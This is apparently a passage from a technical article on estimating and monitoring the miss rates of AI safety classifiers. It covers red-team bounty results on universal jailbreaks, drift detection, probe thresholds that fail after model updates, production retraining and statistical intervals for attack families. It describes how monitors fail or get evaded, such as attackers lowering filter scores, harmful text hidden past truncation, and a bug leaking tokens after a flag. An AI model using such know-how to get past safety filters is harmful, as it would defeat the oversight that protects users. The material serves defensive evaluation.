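| One classifier for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but the intervals overlap. If its true rate were the same as the first system's, red-teamers would find one vulnerability or none in about 12% of searches this long. These figures understate the uncertainty, because queries from one person are not independent. The researchers also raised the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series, so the searches differed.

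The rate of 0.00505 per thousand is the number of successful strategies divided by the number of red-team queries, which include early experiments and repeated attempts at the same question, so it doesn't mean that the filter misses one attack in 198,000. A prompt that gets one harmful answer is a miss, but it adds nothing to the numerator unless the same strategy works on at least five other questions. Once someone has found such a strategy, they can use it repeatedly, and each use is another miss.

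The rate also depends on the red-teamers. If Anthropic had recruited another 200 beginners who sent 198,000 queries and found nothing, the rate would have halved without any change to the classifiers. Giving the red-teamers better tools or more feedback could have raised it.

The same paper includes a more conventional test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks the researchers had never used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe on its own. That is almost 3,000 times one in 198,000, but the two results are not directly comparable because the probe is only part of the final system and the results are measured in different units. The stored test is also limited because the people who wrote those attacks were not responding to this probe's refusals.

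### What a failed search can prove

Red-teaming can reveal missed attacks that no existing dataset contains. Generated tests mostly cover techniques their designers already know, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely on them alone may overfit to a limited set of cases. Red-teamers also attack the whole system. In the 2025 exercise, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Measuring the classifier's miss rate on stored prompts would not have revealed the error.

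A successful attack is strong evidence that the filter misses something, since anyone can repeat it and confirm the miss, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that there is nothing to find, because its result depends on the searchers' effort and skill. For example, participants in the reward programme sent 569,000 queries to the cascade without a probe and found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

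Anthropic said in January 2026 that nobody had yet found one for the final system. Finding none in 1,736 hours gives an upper limit of about one per 580 hours, by the same calculation as before. This limit applies only to people with similar skills, tools and incentives.

Software developer Simon Willison criticised the 2025 exercise for focusing on universal jailbreaks, because a strategy that gets answers to only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. His objection is fair if one harmful answer is enough to cause damage. Anthropic's focus makes more sense for weapons that take many steps to build, but even then an attacker could combine several partial strategies. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by pooling each participant's reports, and found that no participant had answers to more than six of the ten questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

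Measuring the effort an attack takes is still useful, because a filter that attackers can eventually beat may deter many of them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Recording only whether a jailbreak was found would have hidden that improvement.

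*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes recording this effort directly. For each red-teamer, developers plot the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent, then adjust the curve for measures such as account bans, which slow real attackers down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving red-teamers extra advantages because a real attacker may try much harder. It acknowledges that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

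## Drift after release, in the traffic and in the monitored model

After release, users and attackers change their habits and developers update the model behind the filter. The miss rate can then rise for months before anyone notices, because the filter records a missed attack as an ordinary allowed conversation. Red-teamers notice misses because they know which of their own prompts are attacks, but the operator of a live service lacks that information about its traffic.

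### Auditing live traffic

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the filter misses 5% of attacks. Reviewers who read conversations at random will find, on average, one missed attack per 200,000 conversations. An audit of 10,000 conversations has a 5% chance of finding one. If the miss rate rose tenfold, to 50%, the same audit would still find none 61% of the time.

Confirming a 5% limit takes a sample of at least 59 attacks with none missed, and reviewers would have to read about 590,000 random conversations to find that many. At a minute each, this would take almost 10,000 hours. If reviewers also wrongly labelled one benign conversation in 10,000 as an attack, they would report about 20 false misses for every real one.

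Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the filter allows 990,000 conversations, five of them attacks. Four attacks are among the 10,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold, and the fifth is among the other 980,000. If reviewers read 5,000 conversations from each group, they will find about two misses on average, 40 times as many as in a random audit of 10,000 conversations.

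To estimate the total number of misses, they have to correct for the uneven sampling. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that conversation $i$ was in the audit, the estimate is

$$\hat N = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{misses found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

A miss from just below the threshold counts as two, and a miss from the larger group counts as 196. The estimate is right on average if every allowed conversation has some chance of review and the reviewers label it correctly. But in 195 of 196 audits, the reviewers won't see the fifth attack and will estimate about four misses. The method therefore works well for attacks that almost triggered the filter and poorly for a new family of attacks that scores far below the threshold.

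### Watching the scores

Labels are expensive, so operators often watch the filter's scores instead. The scores can change while the miss rate stays the same. Before exams, for example, students may ask more chemistry questions, which raises the average score, while the filter catches the same share of attacks. The miss rate can also rise with little change in the scores overall. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and attackers find a way to lower the scores of all their prompts from 0.9 to 0.1, the filter misses every attack, but the other 9,999 scores stay the same.

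*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tests a common way to monitor scores, the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic*. The monitor keeps a fixed set of reference scores from a period when the filter worked as intended and compares them with the latest $w$ scores. If $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $\hat F_w(x)$ is the same share for the latest scores, the statistic is the largest gap between the two:

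$$D_w = \sup_x \left|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|.$$

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.3 but only 65% of the latest ones are, $D_w$ is at least 0.25. With each new input, the monitor replaces the oldest score in the window with the new one, recalculates $D_w$, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The author set this threshold using 50 streams of harmless prompts, so that only about 3% of them would trigger an alarm.

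The main experiment used two small text classifiers and two larger guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a new source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. The author ran 800 combinations of classifier, source, window size and random seed. In 694 of them, or 86.8%, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered no alarm. The author calls this control-validated detection. With a window of 100 scores, these alarms came after an average of 39.7 inputs from the new source.

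All 800 monitors eventually raised an alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. In 68 of them the alarm came before the change, and in 45 the monitor raised an alarm on the matching unchanged stream (seven runs had both problems). Across the four classifiers, the monitor raised a false alarm on 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, which had only 500 prompts each. A service that receives a million prompts a day handles 2,000 stretches of that length, so even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day.

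The author cautions that the streams switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy. The alarm would go off quickly if the filter correctly scored every harmful prompt near 1, but would not go off at all if the filter missed every harmful prompt by scoring them the same as harmless ones.

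For one source in the experiment, the author hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the software passed only the first 1,000 characters to the classifiers. This cut off the harmful passage in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised the alarm after an average of 25 to 47 inputs, depending on the classifier. The other 100 examples may have contributed, but the monitor was probably responding in large part to the unfamiliar style of the harmless text.

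### How much of the traffic has to change

Real attacks rarely make up most of the traffic. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the window comes from a new source and the rest is unchanged, then, leaving chance variation aside,

$$F_w(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x) = \varepsilon\,\bigl(F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr).$$

The gap between two cumulative shares is at most 1, so $D_w$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$. With one attack in 10,000 conversations, even a complete change in the attacks moves $D_w$ by at most 0.0001. Chance variation in $D_w$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{w}$, so the operator would need windows of about 100 million conversations to detect the change.

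In a simulation with a window of 100 scores, the monitor detected a new source 80% of the time only when that source made up at least 20% of the traffic. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, did better. It detected a new source that made up 4% of the traffic after about 930 inputs, but 4% is still 400 times the share of attacks in the example.

A larger reference set also helps. With 100 reference scores, the alarm threshold was 0.292, and the monitor detected four of ten streams in which the new source grew to 30% of traffic. With 500 reference scores, the threshold fell to 0.187 and the monitor detected all ten.

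Ordinary users can also cause false alarms, because their harmless prompts vary much more than a curated collection. When the author mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. This test used only one of the small classifiers. The author had also removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so the increase might have been larger with unfiltered traffic. CUSUM gave conflicting results, with a false alarm on every stream in one run and almost no effect from the mixture in another.

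Recalibrating the monitor on the mixed traffic reduced its false alarms to 2.6%. For long deployments, the author also recommends updating the reference scores regularly so that gradual changes in harmless traffic don't keep setting off the alarm. But attacks that increase slowly enough also become part of the reference.

### Reweighting old examples to match new inputs

An alarm shows that scores have changed but doesn't show which threshold the filter now needs. The operator could label new attacks to choose one, but new attacks are hard to find. *Density-ratio weighting* reuses the old labelled attacks instead, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common.

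Let $p(x)$ be the density of attack $x$ in the validation data and $q(x)$ its density in the new traffic. The new miss rate at threshold $\tau$ is the share of new attacks that score below it. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ turns this into an average over the old attacks:

$$M_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \int \mathbf{1}[s(x)<\tau]\,q(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf{1}[s(x)<\tau]\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx.$$

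Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ is the weight, and the estimate from $n$ old attacks is

$$\hat M_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)<\tau]}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)}.$$

The earlier filter missed 2% of role-play prompts and 32% of encoded text. Role-play made up 90% of the validation attacks but only half of the new ones, and encoded text made up the rest. The operator therefore gives each role-play prompt in the validation set a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each encoded prompt a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted miss rate is 17%, which is correct for the new mix, and the operator can lower the threshold until that rate is back within the limit.

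The weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. With 180 role-play prompts and 20 encoded ones, it is 72, so the 200 weighted attacks give an estimate about as precise as 72 unweighted ones would.

The method depends on three assumptions. An input that counted as an attack before must still count as one, and the filter must give it the same score. Every kind of attack in the new traffic must appear in the validation data, because no weight can make up for a kind with no examples. The weights must be accurate, even though the operator doesn't know $p$ or $q$.

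Operators can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it sees $n_{\text{old}}$ old inputs and $n_{\text{new}}$ new ones, and its probabilities are accurate, then

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{old}\mid x)} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}.$$

The new inputs don't need labels as long as the same inputs still count as attacks, because the weights for all inputs then differ from the weights for attacks only by a constant factor, which cancels in the estimate. But since nearly all live traffic is benign, the classifier mainly learns how benign prompts have changed.

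### Why the weights collapsed

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* applied this idea to a conformal method that returns every label it can't rule out. The method may return "benign", "attack", both or neither, and the system abstains unless it returns exactly one. The target *coverage*, the share of inputs whose true label is among those returned, was 90%.

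To estimate the weights, the author trained a logistic regression on the safety classifiers' internal activations, which have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the old and new inputs perfectly. It gave each of the 300 old inputs almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to 0.1, the minimum the author allowed. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so coverage hardly improved.

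A linear classifier can perfectly separate old inputs from new ones even when there is no real difference between them. With more dimensions than examples, it can usually separate any two groups, even randomly assigned ones. The author checked this by randomly splitting harmless prompts into groups labelled old and new. For one of the small safety classifiers, the regression labelled 94% of its training examples correctly but was close to guessing on examples outside the training set, with an AUROC of 0.53.

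Effective sample size, the usual warning sign, also fails here. It is low when a few examples have most of the weight, but these weights are all equal, so it takes its highest value, 300 out of 300. An operator who checked only this number would think that the old data matched the new traffic well.

Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights made a perfect separation harder. On the shift to public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both. The number of dimensions can't fully explain the collapse, because the two small classifiers both have 768 and the weights collapsed for only one.

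These gains don't show that reweighting restored a limit on misses. The old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, which violated the method's assumptions and left no old attacks to reweight. Returning both labels also counts as covering the true one, so a system could reach 100% coverage by never choosing between them. The author did not measure how often the system declined to choose.

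### Updating the model under a fixed probe

A probe's miss rate can also change when developers update the model whose activations it reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on 16 updates between publicly released models. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total.

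The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The table gives five examples.

| Update | False alarms after, as a multiple of before | Attacks missed before | Attacks missed after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat version | 17.4 | 60.4% | 20.9% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
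| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 58.0% | 43.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat versions | 2.3 | 22.7% | 16.1% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one later training step | 1.05 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 26.2% | 63.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's figure is slightly higher than the ratio of these two averages because it averages the ratio over many random splits.) Users would notice that many blocked prompts. After the update in the last row, the probe would have blocked fewer users' prompts and the operator would have received fewer complaints, but the probe missed 64% of attacks instead of 26%.

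The AUROC barely changed in any comparison, because shifting all scores equally doesn't affect it. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, lowering all scores by 0.94 standard deviations would reduce false alarms from 1% to about 0.055% and detection from 70% to 33%. Measured detection fell from 74% to 37%. If the threshold had instead been set to allow 5% misses, the same drop in scores would have raised the miss rate to 24%.

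Changes in the average and spread of the benign scores explained most of the changes in the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new average and spread, then counted how many reached the threshold. In 90.5% of 63 comparisons at different layers of the models, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change. Among the 22 comparisons where the rate had clearly changed, this was true of 77%, or 41% if they adjusted only the average.

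How much the scores move depends on the update. Nine of the ten comparisons that began with a base model reading raw text showed large increases in false alarms, as did one other comparison. When the update was a later training step or a new version of a chat model, most thresholds stayed within a factor of two. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. In a separate experiment, training Mistral-7B for 25 steps on a dataset of safe answers raised false alarms at the worst layer to 21 times the target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised them to 1.6 times the target.

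### Checking and resetting the threshold

A model update is easier to test than a change in traffic, because developers can run the same stored prompts through the old and new models. Any difference in the scores must then come from the update. In the first phase of the study, which covered nine of the comparisons that began with a base model, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged 96.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. But it also flagged almost half of the other cases, because it reacts to any change in the scores, including changes far from the threshold. Counting how many stored benign prompts crossed the threshold flagged 93.6% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 88.6% of the rest. A check based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

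Shire and Kim then reset the threshold using 1,000 stored benign prompts. In the nine comparisons of the first phase, the reset returned the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it didn't always restore detection. On one dataset, the updated Mistral-7B probe caught 62.6% of attacks after the reset, compared with 71.3% before the update.

Developers with a miss-rate limit therefore also need to rescore their stored attacks and use those scores to set the threshold. The old labels remain valid, so developers can repeat the original procedure, including its allowance for chance, before they release the new model. The result still applies only to attacks like the stored ones.

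Using live traffic for the reset is riskier, because the operator doesn't know how many attacks it contains. One method sets the new threshold so that the filter flags the same share of traffic as before. This worked when attacks made up 1% of traffic before and after the update. When their share rose to 5%, detection fell to 20–32%, because there were five times as many attacks but the filter could flag no more prompts than before.

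Even a stored set of benign prompts has to be free of attacks. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with high-scoring attacks, the reset threshold caught less than 2% of attacks. The threshold was allowed to flag at most 1% of the set, or ten prompts, and the ten attacks accounted for all of them.

### Simulated changes in the activations

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, describe a much more severe failure. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from the activations of small Qwen models, then artificially changed the activations of the test comments. The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

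A classifier's confidence depends on how far an input is from the decision boundary, so it can stay high when random changes move a comment far onto the wrong side. In this experiment, average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while accuracy fell to about 52%, so an operator who watched average confidence could underestimate the loss of accuracy. A test on stored, labelled comments would reveal it immediately.

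The researchers call the changes small, at 2% of the length of the activation vector. But for their main type of change, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 dimensions. The total length of that noise is about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60,$$

or 60% of the length of the original vector. They also report a collapse when they moved every vector in the same fixed direction. That result is hard to explain, because such a shift adds almost the same amount to every score and should leave the ranking nearly intact.

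The paper acknowledges that the simulated drift may not resemble a real model update. In Shire and Kim's tests of real updates, the AUROC of the main probes never changed by more than 0.0058. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the real updates are better evidence of what developers should expect, which is that the probe can still rank prompts well while the old threshold gives the wrong error rates.

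### A production filter retrained in rounds

Some operators retrain the filter whenever they find a new kind of attack. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the security company Sangfor, describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how Sangfor did this with a filter that it put into production on 30 March 2026. After security staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system checks these, keeps those that are hard for the current filter along with some easier ones, and retrains the filter from its base model on all the data kept so far.

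Between April and June, Sangfor's staff identified 15 new threats, and the system produced an acceptable filter for 14. The paper follows six of them, one per round. The largest improvement was for false claims about which country a territory belongs to, where the filter's score rose from 21.56 to 98.98 out of 100. This is an F1 score, not a detection rate. If $R$ is the detection rate and $b$ the number of false alarms per attack in the test set, then

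$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + b}.$$

If a test set has equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, $b$ is between 0 and 1. An F1 score of 21.56 then means the original filter caught between 12% and 24% of the attacks, and the score of 98.98 means the retrained filter caught at least 98%.

Ming and colleagues report detection rates directly for two other threats. For requests that help people gamble, detection rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, while false alarms fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. For harmful requests presented as role-play, the original filter caught 97.4% but blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play. Retraining reduced those false alarms to 1.7%, and the F1 score rose by 14 points even though detection barely changed.

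The final scores may be slightly too high because the paper appears to use the same test sets to report results and to decide whether a retrained filter is ready for release. Sangfor releases one only if its F1 score on the new threat reaches 95. On separate tests built from published attack methods, the final filter scored 92 to 97, compared with 71 to 82 for the original. These gains are too large to be explained by luck in choosing among a few versions.

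### The threats before anyone noticed them

The original filter's parameters were fixed, so it did not get worse at recognising territorial claims between its release and the day staff identified the problem. It would have missed most of these prompts from its first day in use. The traffic could change, but the test scores don't show when people began to send such prompts. For some of these categories, the definition of harm may also have changed, if Sangfor had never set the filter to block them.

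After the first round of retraining, which targeted attacks in classical Chinese, the filter scored 24.62 on territorial claims, missing most of these prompts. The next round raised the score to 98.98, with nearly all of them caught, but none of the six general safety benchmarks that the researchers tracked moved by more than two points. An operator who relied on those benchmarks would have seen almost no difference between the two versions of the filter.

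Sangfor learned of new attack methods from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. For new harmful subjects, it relied mainly on customers, such as a bank that reported requests for gambling advice. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, counted from when staff start to confirm the threat. That doesn't include the time that attacks went through before anyone reported them.

Sangfor also looks for new subjects automatically. Its system measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar training examples, keeps the most unusual conversations and groups them by similarity. Staff review a group once it has 30 members. If a new kind of attack made up one conversation in 100,000, its group would not reach 30 members until after about three million conversations, even if the system flagged every one as unusual and grouped them all together. A filter that missed 80% of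 these attacks would have let about 24 through by then.

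## How to estimate the uncertainty of a miss-rate limit

Before releasing a filter, developers have no customer reports like Sangfor's. They can still estimate how far the filter's true miss rate may be from the measured rate, but the estimate depends on how they expect future attacks to compare with the tested ones.

Suppose, for example, that developers finalize a policy and then test it on 600 fresh attacks, 60 from each of ten families. The filter misses 30 of them, or 5%.

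| Family | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Miss rate | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 5% |

Because the developers fixed the policy first, the 5% contains no luck from selection.

### Treating the attacks as independent

If the 600 attacks are independent draws from one source, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true miss rate is 3.4% to 7.1%. The usual bell-curve formula gives 3.3% to 6.7%.

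In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the bell-curve formula for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, its intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. They prefer the Wilson interval, another approximation, because Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. For the 600 attacks in the invented data, the Wilson interval is 3.5% to 7.0%, so the choice of formula matters little, and a slightly wide interval is acceptable for a safety limit.

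The assumption of independence matters much more. Attacks in one family share a method, so a filter that misses one of them is more likely to miss the others. The interval from 3.4% to 7.1% is still about right for future attacks from the same ten families in equal shares, but it leaves out the uncertainty about which families attackers will use. Bhatti and Vaddina give a similar warning about their own results, since most of their intervals treat the observed groups of requests as fixed.

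### Treating the families as the unit

Suppose instead that the ten families are a random sample from a much larger population of families, and the developers want the average miss rate across that population. They then have ten observations, which are the ten family miss rates. These have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is

$$\frac{6.03}{\sqrt{10}} = 1.91 \text{ points}.$$

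With ten observations, a 95% *t* interval extends 2.262 standard errors on each side of the mean. Here it runs from 0.7% to 9.3%, more than twice as wide as the interval for independent attacks.

Evaluations of language models have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow for correlation within each group. If family $g$ has $n_g$ attacks and $m_g$ misses, and the overall measured rate is $\hat M$ in $n$ attacks, his formula is almost exactly

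$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g (m_g - n_g \hat M)^2}.$$

The families here average three misses each. The squared differences from that average add up to 118, so the standard error is $\sqrt{118}/600$, or 1.81 points. Treating the attacks as independent gives 0.89 points. On a real reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

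The t interval may also be inaccurate here, because it assumes that the average of ten family rates is roughly normally distributed, and family J's miss rate is four times the mean. Without family J, the developers would have measured a miss rate of 3.3%, with a t interval from 0.9% to 5.7%. This one family therefore accounts for much of both the estimate and its uncertainty.

### Resampling whole families

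Developers can avoid the bell-curve assumption with a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the data they have. To keep attacks from the same family together, they draw ten families at random with replacement, include all 60 attacks from each draw, and calculate the overall miss rate. Some families appear more than once and others not at all. They repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the invented data, that range is 2.0% to 9.0%.

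Drawing individual attacks instead would break up the families and produce an interval close to the one for independent attacks.

Resampling families works poorly when there are few of them. Family J is absent from 35% of the resamples, since $0.9^{10} = 0.35$, and no resample can contain a family worse than J. There can also be very few possible results. When Bhatti and Vaddina resampled three groups of tasks from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, they could get only seven different values.

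More elaborate methods don't remove the difficulty. The *wild cluster bootstrap*, popular in economics, keeps every group but randomly reverses the sign of each group's errors. With ten groups, this gives only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that the method tends to perform worse as groups become fewer or less alike. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that the method's known guarantees for few groups require the groups to be similar in rather restrictive ways, and attack families are rarely alike. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for standard clustered methods and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

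Another option is to assume how miss rates are distributed across families. Bowyer and colleagues suppose that each group's true rate comes from a Beta distribution and estimate the average rate from all the groups together. In their simulations, this was the only method whose intervals were accurate at every sample size. But they generated the data from the model the method assumes, which gave it an advantage. Ten families are too few to check whether real miss rates follow a Beta distribution, especially at the high end.

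### How many independent attacks the data are worth

Correlation within families reduces the effective sample size, as unequal weights did for the reweighted attacks. If each family has $\bar n$ attacks and the correlation between the results of two attacks in the same family is $\rho$, the variance of the measured miss rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1), \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}.$$

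In the invented data, $\rho$ is about 0.06. With 60 attacks per family, even this small value gives a design effect of about 4.6, so the 600 attacks carry about as much information as 130 independent ones.

The formula also shows that the developers would gain far more from adding ten new families than from generating more attacks of the same kinds. As each family grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of families divided by $\rho$, here about 165. Even a million attacks from the existing ten families would give the developers no more information about the average family than 165 independent attacks.

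In one real example, Bhatti and Vaddina used 949 AgentDojo scenarios to test whether a program could predict when an agent would do harm. The 949 scenarios had only 99 distinct *feature vectors*, the lists of numbers that the program reads, so the program could not tell many of them apart. The scenarios came from 40 groups based on the user's task.

A classifier that reads only these features must give the same score to scenarios with the same feature vector, so 949 scenarios test it on at most 99 different inputs. The effective sample size also falls if scenarios in the same task group tend to succeed or fail together. With 949 scenarios in 40 equal groups, the effective sample size would be about 400 for a correlation within groups of 0.06, about 120 for a correlation of 0.3, and 40 if all the scenarios in a group had the same result.

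If a filter missed nothing in a test of this size, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.3% if the developers counted 949 independent attacks, 3.0% if they counted 99 and 7.2% if they counted 40. The test would therefore confirm a 5% limit with either of the first two counts, but not with the third.

The right unit may also be a conversation, a user or a whole run of an agent. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) calibrated a monitor for the vision system of a simulated aircraft. Successive images from one run are strongly correlated, so the guarantee covers whole runs instead of treating each image as a new example.

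### Predicting an eleventh family

An interval for the average miss rate across families doesn't limit the miss rate of any particular new family. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) develops predictions for new groups by assuming *hierarchical exchangeability*, which here means that neither the order of the families nor the order of the attacks within each family carries information.

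Suppose the developers test the filter on 60 attacks from an eleventh family. If the eleven families are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest miss rate, so the chance that the new family does worse than all ten old ones is at most 1 in 11, or 9.1% (ties can only lower it). The chance of more than 12 misses in the new family is therefore at most 9.1%. By the same reasoning, the chance of more than three misses, which would exceed the 5% limit, is at most 3 in 11, or 27%.

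The comparison uses measured miss rates. Family J's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 32%, based on its Clopper-Pearson interval, so a new family's true rate could exceed 20%.

Like the limit from conformal risk control, the 1 in 11 figure holds only on average, here over the sets of ten families that the developers might have collected. For a claim with 95% confidence, they can calculate the largest share $q$ of all families that could be worse than the worst of ten independently drawn ones. Setting $(1-q)^{10} = 0.05$ gives 26%. Lowering that share to 5% would require 59 families, which is also the number of attacks that the umbrella algorithm needs for a 5% limit.

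Assuming a Beta distribution gives a more precise answer. The Beta distribution with the same mean and correlation as the invented data has parameters of about 0.78 and 14.8, which gives a new family about a 2% chance of having a true miss rate above 20%. But that 2% depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution, because only one of the ten families is near 20%.

New families are even harder to cover when the developers use the same data to set the threshold. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) explain in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* that an observation from a new group is not exchangeable with pooled data that contain several observations from one group. One of their solutions is to pick one observation at random from each group. For the filter, this would leave ten attacks, one per family, to predict the score of an attack from an eleventh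 family. The method is valid but ignores most of the data.

Lee and colleagues' method uses every attack. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, describe how it gives each of $K$ known groups a weight of $1/(K+1)$ and reserves the remaining $1/(K+1)$ for the new group, whose scores it treats as the worst possible. Applied to a threshold for missed attacks, this becomes

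$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \hat M_j + 1}{K+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat M_j$ is the measured miss rate of family $j$. With ten families, the left side is at least 1/11 even if the filter misses nothing. No threshold can then meet a 5% limit for attacks from a new family, however many attacks each old family has. Nineteen families are the minimum, and they allow no misses. With 40 families, the average miss rate can be up to 2.6%.

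After release, the developers may obtain a few attacks from the new family. They can't simply add these as another group, because its size would depend only on when they stopped collecting. Mallick and colleagues assign the new group the size of a randomly chosen old group and treat its unseen scores as the worst possible. The developers can then use the few attacks to help set the threshold.

All of these methods assume that the new attack family is a random draw from the same population as the old ones. This assumption fails when someone designs a family after studying the filter. Mallick and colleagues also assume that the size of a group is unrelated to its contents. That can fail for attacks collected from live traffic, because more people use a method that gets past the filter, which makes its group larger.

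### Changing the mix of known families

If attackers keep to the ten known families but come to prefer family J, the developers can calculate the result with the mixture formula. The other nine families have 18 misses in 540 attacks, or 3.33%. If $w$ is J's share of attacks and the others split the rest equally, the overall miss rate is

$$M(w) = 0.20w + 0.0333(1-w).$$

| Family J's share of attacks | Overall miss rate |
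|---|---|
| 10% (as tested) | 5.0% |
| 25% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 11.7% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

These rates also have sampling error, which increases as J gets more weight. If J's share were one half, the overall rate would be 11.7%, but replacing J's 20% with the ends of its interval would give overall rates of 7.1% and 17.8%. The developers could narrow that range by testing more attacks from J, although testing more attacks from the same ten families would do little to improve the estimate for an average family.

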